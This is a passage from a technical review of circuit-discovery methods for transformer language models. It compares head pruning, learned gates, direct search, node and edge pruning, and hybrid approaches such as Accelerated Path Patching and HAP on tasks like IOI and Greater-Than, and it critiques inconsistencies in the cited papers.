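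The evidence for self-repair is strong and covers both single heads and whole layers. But neither McGrath and colleagues nor Rushing and Nanda compared vanilla with contrastive pruning, or measured whether self-repair varies in strength across Andersen and colleagues' tasks.

### Tasks that depend on MLP blocks

Andersen and colleagues prune only attention heads, but some tasks rely on MLP blocks for much of the computation. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared the effects of removing heads and MLP neurons from GPT-2 Small. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the heads or the neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights or at random. They did not retrain any of the 12 resulting models.

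These are the results at 30%, with the average logit difference in brackets:

| What was removed | IOI accuracy | Greater-Than accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% (2.94) | 94.0% (2.86) |
| Heads, by weight size | 51.4% (0.20) | 66.1% (1.20) |
| Heads, at random | 36.4% (−0.71) | 49.9% (1.07) |
| Neurons, by weight size | 17.7% (−2.48) | 0.2% (−0.58) |
| Neurons, at random | 35.6% (−0.90) | 33.8% (0.42) |

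Removing the 43 heads (30%) with the smallest query weights reduced IOI accuracy to about the level of guessing between the two names. It removed 10 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Removing 43 heads at random would remove about eight of them, so ranking heads by the size of their query weights was no better than chance at keeping the circuit intact. This ranking uses no activations, which makes it cruder than vanilla or contrastive pruning.

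Removing neurons left all 26 circuit heads in place, but the model now gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. The name movers' direct contribution to the logit difference fell from +3.58 to −1.10. Head 9.6 put 65% of its attention on the subject and only 5% on the indirect object, so it still copied a name, but the wrong one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to damage in the residual stream, since the heads rely on information that the MLP blocks put there. At higher sparsity the bias toward the wrong name weakened, and accuracy rose to 33.7% and then 42.2%.

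Greater-Than depends on MLP blocks more directly. The largest direct contributions to its answer come from the MLP blocks in layers 9 and 10 (0.87 and 0.86), then layer 8 (0.56). The most important head, 9.1, contributes 0.55. Removing 30% of the neurons by weight size left almost no correct answers, while removing 30% of the heads the same way left two-thirds of the answers correct.

Logit differences give a fairer comparison between the tasks than accuracies, which are not directly comparable because IOI is a choice between two names and Greater-Than has many possible answers. Removing heads by weight size reduced the logit difference by 93% on IOI and 58% on Greater-Than, which is consistent with Greater-Than relying less on heads. But removing neurons also reduced the logit difference proportionally more on IOI. Both tasks need the MLP blocks, and they differ most clearly in how much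 removing heads affects them. Removing 30% of the neurons is also a larger cut than removing the same share of heads, because GPT-2 Small has about twice as many weights in its MLP blocks as in its heads.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka's explanation of the neuron results contradicts their description of the method. They describe removing the neurons with the smallest weights, but attribute the damage to removing those with the largest weights, which they believe carry the information about names and positions.

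The results do not show which description is right. At 30% sparsity, choosing neurons by weight size damaged both tasks more than choosing them at random, as might be expected if the largest neurons were removed. But it damaged general text prediction less, with a perplexity of 75 compared with 102 for random selection, which is more consistent with removing the smallest. If the smallest neurons were removed, the explanation fails. If the largest were removed, the comparison between components is unfair, because it compares removing the smallest heads with removing the largest neurons.

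The random neuron results avoid this problem and still show serious damage, so the conclusion that both tasks need MLP blocks does not depend on the disputed ranking. However, these results come from a single random seed. Faumi and Sumanathilaka present their findings on two circuits in one small model as hypotheses to test elsewhere.

None of these experiments tests whether reliance on MLP blocks explains the difference between vanilla and contrastive pruning. This reliance could make the comparison less informative on Greater-Than, where the heads appear to perform a smaller part of the computation. Andersen and colleagues suggest adding MLP blocks to the search, which FLAP would allow.

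## Can learned gates and direct search find smaller sets of heads?

Vanilla and contrastive pruning score each head, so they can only return the highest-scoring heads, which may not be the best set of that size. Suppose that heads A and B can each detect the repeated name in an IOI prompt, that head C copies the other name to the output, and that the three heads score 5, 4 and 3. Keeping the top two heads gives A and B, which can't produce the name. A and C can, but no score cut-off selects that pair. Testing heads one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because A and B form an OR gate, so each looks dispensable while the other is present.

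GPT-2 Small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, far too many to try. Learned gates, like those Voita and colleagues used on a translation model, replace that search with gradient descent. Training adjusts all the gates together and penalises open ones. Once the gates for heads A and C are open, opening B's gate brings almost no improvement, so the penalty can close it.

Learned gates can remove a large share of a model's heads when the goal is general performance. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, 2026) used Wikipedia text to train an on-off gate for each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads. The training objective penalised open gates, and penalised prediction errors only when they exceeded the full model's. Training closed the gates on 729 heads, and perplexity on other Wikipedia text fell from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 heads at random raised perplexity to 146.82.

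Closing the heads removed most of the model's ability to recall memorised text. Given the first 16 tokens of a memorised passage, the full model could reproduce the next 16 for 5,590 passages, but the pruned model could do so for only 315. A closed gate therefore shows only that a head is redundant for the data used in training. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro compared the gates with random removal but not with a ranking, so their experiment doesn't show that choosing heads jointly is better than scoring them individually.

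### Fitting the gates twice

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) put a gate on each head, just before the layer's output matrix, to find the heads behind a particular task. They freeze the model's weights and learn only one number per head, so a fit takes minutes even for a model with billions of weights. A fully closed gate is the same as zero ablation. The method needs only prompts with their correct continuations, not corrupted prompts. The continuations can be long, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems.

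Training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(Gₕ).

The first sum runs over the examples and measures how badly the gated model predicts the target text y after prompt x. The second sum runs over the heads and is the regulariser, a term that pushes every gate in one direction. The inverse sigmoid σ⁻¹ rises from large negative values for gates near 0 to large positive values for gates near 1, so a positive λ pushes gates open and a negative λ pushes them closed. Nam and colleagues keep this push small enough that the prediction error dominates.

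After a single fit, a gate could be near 1 either because the head helps or because closing it makes no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates in stages.

1. Fit with λ = 0 to get a common starting point.
2. Continue from there with λ above 0, which encourages the model to keep heads. Call the result G⁺.
3. Start again from the same point with λ below 0, which encourages it to remove heads. Call the result G⁻.

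In both fits, a head's gate stays open if the task requires the head and closed if the head harms the task. If the head makes no difference, its gate depends only on the regulariser, so it opens in one fit and closes in the other. The table shows the scores that three invented heads would get.

| Head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitating: G⁻ | Interfering: 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevant: G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
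| Helps | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Harms | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Makes no difference | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

(The running text of the paper swaps G⁺ and G⁻ in the last formula, which would give an irrelevant head a score near zero. The version in its table of definitions is the one that works.)

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 10 random seeds for each combination of model and task. They counted a head as facilitating or irrelevant if the score was at least 0.5. The last two columns of the table below give the range over the four models.

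| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant | Facilitating in every seed | Facilitating in at least one seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Commonsense questions | 27.4% | 64.6% | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

Mathematics needs about twice as many heads as syntax. Nam and colleagues suggest that this is because mathematics is more complex and takes several steps. The data may also contribute, since written solutions mix English, algebra and mathematical typesetting, and a head that matters for any of these can count as facilitating.

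The results on syntax vary widely between seeds. One fit marks about a quarter of the heads as facilitating, but at most 1.5% are facilitating in all ten fits (about 14 of 1,024 heads in the 8-billion-parameter model). The same head can be facilitating in one fit and interfering in another. In every model, more than half of the heads were interfering in at least one fit, but at most 0.2% were in all ten. A single fit therefore gives one set of heads that can do the task, and a different seed usually gives another.

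Within a fit, the scores predict the effect of switching heads on or off. Nam and colleagues started from G⁺, toggled the heads in order of score, and compared the probability of the target text. Switching off facilitating heads lowered that probability, switching off interfering heads raised it, and switching off irrelevant heads hardly changed it.

They also compared the scores with heads that activation patching had identified in two other sets of tasks. Using each head's highest facilitation score over 10 or 20 fits, they found that these heads scored significantly higher than the rest. This is better evidence that the gates identify nearly all the important heads than that they identify only important ones. Across the three main tasks, 84% of all heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one seed.

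The objective also rewards good answers, whether or not the full model would give them. On IOI, for example, training could close the gates of the negative name movers even though the model uses them. These heads might then be classified as interfering, but a circuit built only from facilitating heads would omit them.

### Separating two forms of one task

Ordinary causal head gating can't show which part of a task a head serves. To give the opposite of a word after ten worked examples, a model has to infer that the examples are pairs of opposites and then produce the right word, and the gates keep the heads for both. Nam and colleagues' contrastive version separates these by fitting one set of gates to two forms of a task. The gates should preserve performance on one form and destroy it on the other:

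contrastive loss = loss on the form to keep − loss on the form to forget.

(Contrastive pruning, by comparison, involves no training.) The formula can't be quite complete as printed. Nam and colleagues set λ below 0 to encourage sparsity, but the regulariser depends only on λ and the gates, so it is the same in both losses and cancels out.

They tried this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with six short tasks: opposites, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. Each task had two forms, one with ten examples and one with a written instruction and a single example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth, holding out each task in turn, in both directions.

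Forgetting carried over to the held-out task. Accuracy on the ten-example form fell to zero when the gates had learned to disable that form, and accuracy also collapsed when they had learned to disable the instruction form. But gates could cause this by damaging the model in general, so the accuracy that remains on the other form is more informative.

| Held-out task | Examples survive when gates forget instructions | Instructions survive when gates forget examples |
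|---|---|---|
| Opposites | no | no |
| Capitalisation | yes | no |
| Capital cities | no | yes |
| English to French | yes | yes |
| Past tenses | yes | yes |
| Plurals | yes | no |

Accuracy with the retained prompt form held up in seven of the 12 tests. The results for plurals were uneven. Gates trained to suppress performance with instructions reduced accuracy with ten examples only from 98% to 92%. Accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 21% when the gates were trained to suppress performance with examples, a drop that Nam and colleagues nevertheless describe as more modest. They conclude that the model may use separable heads for the two forms, but that this depends on the task. The five failures suggest that the heads used to interpret a request overlap with those used to carry it out.

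### Searching for heads that can stand in for one another

Direct search tests sets of heads without training gates. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) uses it to look for a (K, ε)-minimum sufficient head circuit, which is a set in which any K heads can recover a chosen share, ε, of the performance that the model loses without the important heads.

They measure performance on tasks with two labels, such as correct and incorrect sums. They take the last layer's vector at the end of the text, reduce it to five dimensions or fewer, and train a linear classifier to separate the labels. The score S is the classifier's accuracy. It shows whether information about the label reaches the last layer, but a model can contain that information and still give the wrong answer.

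Let M be all the model's heads and B a baseline with important heads removed. The circuit H is the smallest set for which every choice of K heads, H′, satisfies

S((M without H) + H′) ≥ S(B) + ε × (S(M) − S(B)).

Chowdhary and colleagues use K = 10 and ε = 0.25. On arithmetic in Gemma-9B, a Google language model, the full model scores 0.99 and the baseline 0.55, so the threshold is 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.44 = 0.66. Any ten heads from the circuit must bring the classifier to 66% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so "sufficient" is a much weaker requirement here than it is for a path-patching circuit.

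The inequality is also too easy to satisfy by itself. If H has exactly K heads, the only choice of H′ is H, and putting it back restores the full model, so any K heads in the model would pass. The definition makes sense only if the rest of the model also contributes little without the circuit, a condition that Chowdhary and colleagues list as a property of the circuit.

Their search has two stages.

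1. Remove all the heads from five neighbouring layers at a time and record how far the score falls. The quarter of layers with the largest effects supply the candidate heads, and the model without them is the baseline.
2. Draw ten random subsets containing half the candidates, and restore each one to the baseline in turn.
3. If the worst subset falls below the threshold, discard all its heads. If every subset passes, halve the subset size, but never below K.
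4. Stop when the subsets have K heads and all ten pass.

The search comes with a mathematical guarantee about subsets that should fail the test but never appear in the random draws. Let q be the share of candidates that contribute little, and t the largest share of such heads that a subset can contain and still pass. With N random draws, the expected number of missed subsets is at most

(number of low-impact heads) / (tK + 1) × exp(−2NK(q − t)²).

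With N = K = 10, q = 0.5 and t = 0.3, the exponential is about 0.0003, so the search would almost certainly catch a bad subset. With q = 0.35, it is about 0.61, so the bound guarantees very little. Because pruning lowers q, the guarantee weakens as the search goes on.

The guarantee assumes that a subset's success depends on a sharp cut-off in its share of low-impact heads, which Chowdhary and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. It doesn't show that the final set is the smallest, and the search can still discard a useful head because it was drawn alongside poor ones.

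Chowdhary and colleagues ran the search 20 times on each of three tasks: a grammar task (telling "that actress" from "that actresses"), checking sums, and checking the answers to short word problems. The grammar circuits were mainly in layers 0 to 6, the word-problem circuits in layers 0 to 3 and 11 to 20, and the arithmetic circuits throughout the network. Each run considers only a quarter of the layers, so the wide spread of the arithmetic circuits must come partly from different runs selecting different layers.

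Chowdhary and colleagues found that a few heads, which they call super-heads, appeared in almost every run for grammar or arithmetic. No head appeared as consistently for word problems. Different tasks had few super-heads in common, but when the comparison included heads chosen less consistently, grammar and arithmetic shared about 20% of their heads.

At an intermediate level, arithmetic shared about 10% with word problems and about 9% with grammar. Chowdhary and colleagues take this as a sign that arithmetic and word problems share more of their important heads, but a difference of one percentage point in one model is weak support. They don't report how many heads the circuits contain.

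### Training masks to match the full model

Choosing heads jointly has a risk of its own. With so many subsets available, training might assemble heads that solve the task in a way the full model does not. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, argue that zero and mean ablation encourage this, and causal head gating uses zeros. They instead give each part of the model a mask m, which mixes its activations on matched prompts:

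output = m × clean activation + (1 − m) × corrupted activation.

A mask of 1 leaves the part alone, and a mask of 0 replaces its output with the output from the corrupted prompt. The corrupted prompt favours a different answer, so removing a part that distinguishes the two answers makes the model worse at the task.

The masks apply simultaneously to whole attention and MLP blocks, individual heads, and individual neurons. Closing a block's mask removes everything in it. The training loss rewards matching the full model's predictions, giving the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, and closing as many masks as possible. During training, the masks take random values that are often exactly 0 or 1, so rounding them at the end changes little.

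On GPT-2 Small, the method learns 55,465 masks from 150 to 200 training examples. The resulting circuits contain 34 of the model's 144 heads for IOI, 32 for gendered pronouns and 9 for Greater-Than. They give the right answer a higher score than the wrong one in 95.8%, 98.4% and 99.2% of cases, respectively.

The IOI circuit has no heads in layers 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 11, which contain eight of the 26 heads in the circuit Wang and colleagues found by path patching. The two circuits can therefore share at most 18 heads. The eight missing heads include both previous-token heads and two of the four S-inhibition heads. They may be missing because their corrupted outputs work just as well, or because other heads perform the same function.

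The circuits for IOI and Greater-Than both keep six of the 12 MLP blocks, although Haider and colleagues describe IOI as dependent on these blocks and Greater-Than as able to do without most of them. The circuits differ in how many neurons they keep within the blocks. In the first MLP layer, the method removed 74% of the neurons for IOI and 91% for Greater-Than.

The circuits in the Llama models make up a smaller share of the heads than those in GPT-2 Small, although three of the four contain more heads.

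| Model | Heads in the model | IOI circuit | Pronoun circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 34 (24%) | 32 (22%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 58 (11%) | 32 (6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 92 (9%) | 56 (5%) |

For IOI in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, runs with five different random seeds selected very similar heads, whereas the fits in causal head gating varied more. The two methods use different data, ablations and objectives, so it isn't clear which difference makes the masks more stable.

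The Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 XL consists of 100 heads, all 25 in each of four layers. Haider and colleagues take this as evidence that the computation is highly localised. But nine heads were enough in GPT-2 Small, so it is also possible that training selected whole blocks without separating the useful heads in them from the rest.

### What a list of heads leaves out

A head-level mask keeps or removes each head as a whole. If an induction head in the IOI circuit sends useful information to the S-inhibition heads and unrelated information to ten other heads, the mask has to keep all of these connections or none. It also can't show that S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries rather than their keys or values. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their masks show which parts are necessary but not which ones exchange information.

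*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts the masks on the connections between components instead. For every pair of components, a mask decides whether the later one receives the earlier one's clean or corrupted output. A head has separate incoming connections for its query, key and value. The method trains the masks to keep the circuit's predictions close to the full model's while increasing the share of connections removed. Bhaskar and colleagues also added a mask for each component, because training with connection masks alone had trouble removing enough connections.

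The extra detail requires more memory. Normally, a model adds each output to the residual stream and doesn't need to keep a separate copy. With Edge Pruning, every component may receive a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the model has to store them all separately.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared their method with ACDC, which tests one connection at a time, and edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to connections. All three methods removed about 96.6% of the connections in GPT-2 Small on IOI. The error is the KL divergence, which is 0 when the circuit's predicted probabilities match the model's exactly.

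| Method | Error, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | Error, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

At this level of sparsity, ACDC did worse than choosing at random between the two names, which would give an error of 0.69. Edge Pruning matched ACDC's best comparable circuit with 2.65 times fewer connections. Its advantage was smaller on gendered pronouns and on a version of IOI with only one sentence template. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing connections one at a time works well enough on such simple tasks.

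Edge Pruning also perfectly recovered the circuits in two small transformers compiled from known programs, one that reverses a list and one that tracks how often a symbol has appeared. This is stronger evidence than agreement with a path-patching circuit because the correct circuits are known, although the models are far simpler than GPT-2.

Learning masks doesn't guarantee a better result than testing parts one at a time, as ACDC does. Conmy and colleagues found that other pruning methods, including one that learned masks over components, did worse than ACDC. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore left those methods out of their comparison.

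The method's largest test was on CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. Bhaskar and colleagues prompted it to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True", using either a written instruction or three worked examples, and found a circuit for each type of prompt.

| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
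| Found with an instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Connections in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The larger circuit contains 63% of the smaller one's connections, and each circuit works fairly well on the other form. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that much of the mechanism is the same. Nam and colleagues, who could switch off one form and often keep the other, emphasise separate mechanisms.

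These results are compatible because fewer than half of the connections in the example circuit are shared, and disabling a form requires only that some of the heads it needs are unique to it. The studies also used different models and tasks, and contrastive gating specifically searches for a set of heads that separates the two forms.

Haider and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 Small shows the benefits and drawbacks of masking connections. For their own circuits, they counted every possible connection between the remaining parts, so the share of connections removed is a conservative estimate.

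| Task | Error, node pruning | Error, Edge Pruning | Connections removed, node pruning | Connections removed, Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.466 | 0.169 | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.337 | 0.070 | 94.7% | 98.9% |
| Greater-Than | 0.048 | 0.044 | 99.2% | 98.8% |

Edge Pruning is more faithful on all three tasks, though only barely on Greater-Than. But it tends to leave more components partly connected. On IOI, 82 heads remain at least partly connected in its circuit, compared with 34 for node pruning. One circuit can therefore have fewer connections but more heads than another, and which one counts as minimal depends on what the researcher plans to inspect.

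### What the methods need and how large their circuits are

Learned gates need less preparation than contrastive pruning in one case and about the same in the others.

| Method | Data | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Causal head gating | prompts with correct continuations | minutes per fit, with several fits advisable |
| Minimum sufficient head circuit | examples labelled correct or incorrect | no running time given |
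| Node pruning | clean and corrupted pairs, with right and wrong answers | 350 seconds and 6.3 GB of memory on GPT-2 Small |
| Edge Pruning | clean and corrupted pairs | 2,756 seconds and 33.4 GB on GPT-2 Small |
| Sparse-autoencoder codes | positive and negative examples of equal length | under 15 seconds on GPT-2 Small |

Haider and colleagues give the memory figures for both node pruning and Edge Pruning. Their time for Edge Pruning matches the one Bhaskar and colleagues published, so they may not have timed both methods on the same machine. The difference in hardware is greater for larger models. Node pruning ran on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a single 40 GB GPU, while Edge Pruning used 32 H100 GPUs for CodeLlama-13B.

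The last method in the table is the quickest, but it again scores each head separately. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, a small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to compress the outputs of all the heads into a few features. It trains on only ten prompts, some that require the task and some that don't. Each head's output on a prompt then gets a code, which is the index of its strongest feature. The circuit consists of the heads with many codes that appear only on prompts that require the task. Like contrastive pruning, this method finds heads that behave differently on those prompts, but it doesn't test whether the model's answer depends on them.

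On IOI it selected 40 heads and, unlike several earlier methods, found the negative name movers. However, the researchers chose the cut-off that best matched Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, and someone studying a new task would have no known circuit to match.

Only some of these methods report a number of heads for the tasks that Andersen and colleagues used. These are the counts for GPT-2 Small, with vanilla and contrastive pruning at their cliff points. The path-patching column gives the circuits from Andersen and colleagues' automatic search, so it lists 21 heads for IOI rather than the 26 that Wang and colleagues found:

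| Task | Automatic path patching | Vanilla pruning | Contrastive pruning | Node pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 49 | 22 | 34 |
| Gendered pronouns | 5 | 35 | 29 | 32 |
| Greater-Than | 8 | 16 | 31 | 9 |

By this count, learned masks found a clearly smaller set than both pruning rankings only on Greater-Than, and they never found a smaller set than path patching. But the counts aren't directly comparable, because Andersen and colleagues leave every MLP block running normally, while node pruning also replaces at least half of the blocks, so its heads get much less support from them.

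The measures of success also differ. Accuracy in node pruning is how often the right answer scores higher than the wrong one, whereas Andersen and colleagues report the share of the logit difference restored. A circuit with half the model's logit difference could still have high accuracy. Node pruning also trains directly for a large gap between the two answers, and its IOI circuit has a logit difference of 5.01, compared with 3.62 for Edge Pruning's.

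A fair test would learn gates for the heads alone, leave the MLP blocks intact, and compare the result with vanilla and contrastive rankings on the same prompts at the same level of performance. None of these studies ran such a test, so the case for choosing heads jointly relies on the reasons rankings can fail and on Edge Pruning's advantage over methods that score connections one at a time.

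## Can pruning make path patching and edge pruning cheaper?

Scoring attention heads takes little compute but keeps too many of them, while path patching and Edge Pruning (which learns a mask for each connection) find better circuits but take much more compute. Researchers have therefore combined the two approaches, using a quick method to discard most of the model and a slow one to search what remains. If the quick method discards a necessary head, the slow one usually can't recover it, though it can still remove useless heads that remain.

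### Pruning heads before path patching

Andersen and colleagues call their combination Accelerated Path Patching (APP). It has four steps:

1. Prune heads by their vanilla scores, stopping at a cliff point.
2. Start again from the full model and prune by the contrastive scores.
3. Take the union of the two sets, which contains every head that survived either round.
4. Run automatic path patching with only the heads in this merged set as candidates.

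They use the union because vanilla pruning can remove context-sensitive heads, while contrastive pruning can remove necessary heads that don't vary with context. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the two sets share 17 heads and their union has 54. The union contains 19 of the 21 reference heads, more than either set alone. A random set of 54 heads would contain about eight of the reference heads.

Part of this argument for the union doesn't hold. Path patching will drop any head whose output is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts, even if vanilla pruning kept it. The vanilla set can help only by adding heads whose output changes but whose contrastive score was too low. The three reference heads it adds on IOI must be heads like this, because path patching found them in the full model.

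The paper reports the reduction in candidate heads as 56% on average in one place and at least 56% in another. The published set sizes support the second figure, with a minimum reduction of 56% and an average of 65% across the 20 combinations of model and task.

The saving in compute can be much larger, because discarding a head removes it both as a sender and as a possible receiver. If every head became a receiver, keeping 44% of the heads would leave only about 19% of the sender-receiver pairs. Andersen and colleagues report a speed-up of 59.63% to 93.27%, and 2.45 to 14.87 times fewer arithmetic operations. These ranges are probably the same measurement in two forms, since 14.87 times fewer operations is a reduction of 93.27%. But Andersen and colleagues also say that computation time followed a similar pattern. Operations fell by a factor of 4.11 to 14.87 in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-7B,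 and by a factor of 2.45 to 8.33 in the two smaller models.

### What the faster search misses

These are the results for GPT-2 Small, with the share of the logit difference restored in brackets:

| Task | Full path patching | Merged set | APP | Reference heads in merged set | Reference heads in APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 heads (97%) | 54 heads (93%) | 19 heads (82%) | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
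| Greater-Than | 8 heads (80%) | 37 heads (73%) | 18 heads (77%) | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Pronouns | 5 heads (75%) | 48 heads (69%) | 5 heads (75%) | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Induction | 22 heads (93%) | 47 heads (89%) | 16 heads (90%) | 20 of 22 | 15 of 22 |
| Docstring | 36 heads (60%) | 60 heads (76%) | 26 heads (56%) | 35 of 46 | 24 of 36 |

(The docstring row uses two different reference circuits, so its last two columns are not comparable.)

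On IOI, the 19 heads that APP keeps restore 82.47% of the logit difference, compared with 96.95% for the 21 heads that path patching finds in the full model. Eighteen of the 19 belong to the reference circuit, giving a recall of 86% and a precision of 95%. Looser thresholds don't close the gap, and the loosest, which keeps 44 heads, restores 92.14%.

APP's recall can't exceed that of the merged set, because path patching can't select a head outside that set. This limit matters most on IOI in GPT-2 Large, where the reference circuit has 193 heads. The merged set contains 103 of them (53%), and APP finds 92 (48%). Pruning therefore accounts for 90 of the 101 missing heads. APP's circuit restores 68% of the logit difference, compared with 93% for the reference.

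In that case, the merged set restores 87% even though it lacks nearly half of the reference heads. Good performance after the first stage is therefore weak evidence that this stage kept the right heads, yet performance determines the cliff points.

The second stage can also lose heads that pruning kept. The merged set for gendered pronouns contains all five reference heads, but APP finds only four. This may be because path patching uses a relative threshold, which requires a head's effect to differ from the mean by at least K standard deviations. Suppose a receiver has 20 earlier heads, two with an effect of 0.1 and 18 with none. Ignoring the adjustment for early layers, the threshold is 0.07 when K is 2, so both heads with an effect qualify. If pruning discards 12 of the heads with no effect and APP calculates the threshold from the remaining eight, the threshold rises to 0.11 and neither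 head qualifies.

The IOI results fit this explanation. With a minimum effect of 0.01 and K = 1, path patching selects 34 heads from the full model and 19 from the pruned one. For induction, it selects more heads after pruning (15) than before (8), so the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

Andersen and colleagues report an average performance of 70.42% for APP and 76.00% for path patching across all four models and five tasks. The path patching average uses larger circuits from an earlier comparison for four of the 20 model-task combinations. With the circuits from the direct comparison, path patching averages 74.60%, so APP is about 4 points behind instead of nearly 6.

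The averages hide large differences between the methods, in both directions. On gendered pronouns in Qwen2.5-0.5B, path patching restores 87% of performance and APP restores 61%. On the same task in GPT-2 Large, APP restores 80% with 23 heads, while path patching restores 74% with 73. Choosing circuits to meet a 75% target also brings the scores closer together. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, both methods meet the target, but APP needs 18 heads and path patching needs 8.

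### Estimating effects before pruning connections

The opposite arrangement uses a causal estimate as the quick first stage and learned pruning as the slow second one. The estimate is edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced to score every connection at once:

score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean.

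Here e_clean and e_corrupted are the activations a connection carries on the two prompts, and L is the logit difference. The score predicts how much L would change if the connection carried its corrupted activation. For example, if the activation changes by (1, −2) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1), the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. EAP keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections there are.

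EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though its individual estimates were poor. On the docstring task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the effects that Syed and colleagues measured by swapping activations, and they tended to be about twice as large. EAP can therefore be useful for ranking connections without giving reliable effect sizes. When Syed and colleagues ran ACDC on the connections that EAP kept, they recovered the known docstring circuit better than with EAP alone.

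Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, applied the same idea to Edge Pruning, a combination that *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* had suggested. Their method, HAP, first uses EAP with a low threshold to discard the weakest connections. (Their formula subtracts the activations in the opposite order, which reverses the sign but not the ranking by absolute value.) The EAP scores also set the starting values of Edge Pruning's masks. Training then looks for a circuit H within the full model G that behaves like the model and satisfies

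1 − |H|/|G| ≥ c,

where |H| and |G| are numbers of connections and c is the target sparsity. With c = 0.94, a circuit in GPT-2 Small can keep at most about 1,900 of the 32,000 connections.

Gu and colleagues compared the three methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small at about 94% sparsity, using the same type of GPU. Accuracy here is measured against the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
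|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 seconds |
| HAP | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 seconds |

HAP took 46% less time than Edge Pruning. Its circuit was slightly worse on accuracy and logit difference, and almost identical on KL divergence. Gu and colleagues tested only this one task and model, and did not tune the first-stage threshold. They also don't say how many connections the first stage left, so it isn't clear whether HAP saved time by training fewer masks or by starting them from better values.

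HAP kept all four S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), while EAP alone missed some of them at high sparsity. This fits an earlier finding by Syed and colleagues that scores for connections from S-inhibition, previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads were centred on zero. Connections from name movers had mostly negative scores, as expected for heads that raise the logit difference. A strict EAP threshold could therefore keep heads near the output and remove the earlier heads that influence them.

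If the first stage removes low-scoring connections, training can't bring them back, but if it only gives their masks low starting values, training can still raise them. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* describes a version that uses the scores only as starting values and calculates them with a more accurate form of EAP, which averages gradients at several points between the two inputs.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports this version's results on hidden test data. Its performance score, combined over circuits of different sizes, was 2.37 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for the improved EAP scores alone. The gain was much smaller on IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B (1.71 compared with 1.63), and there was none on multiple-choice questions in that model (1.16 for both). The team's own paper gives the baseline for IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B as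 1.73, which would turn the small gain into a small loss. These results measure what the slow stage adds to the quick one, but not whether the starting values save time.

### What each first stage is likely to discard

| First stage | Likely to discard |
|---|---|
| Vanilla pruning | heads with small weights or weak activity on clean prompts |
| Contrastive pruning | heads whose activity barely changes between the prompts |
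| EAP | connections whose activations barely change, or whose effect the gradient underestimates |

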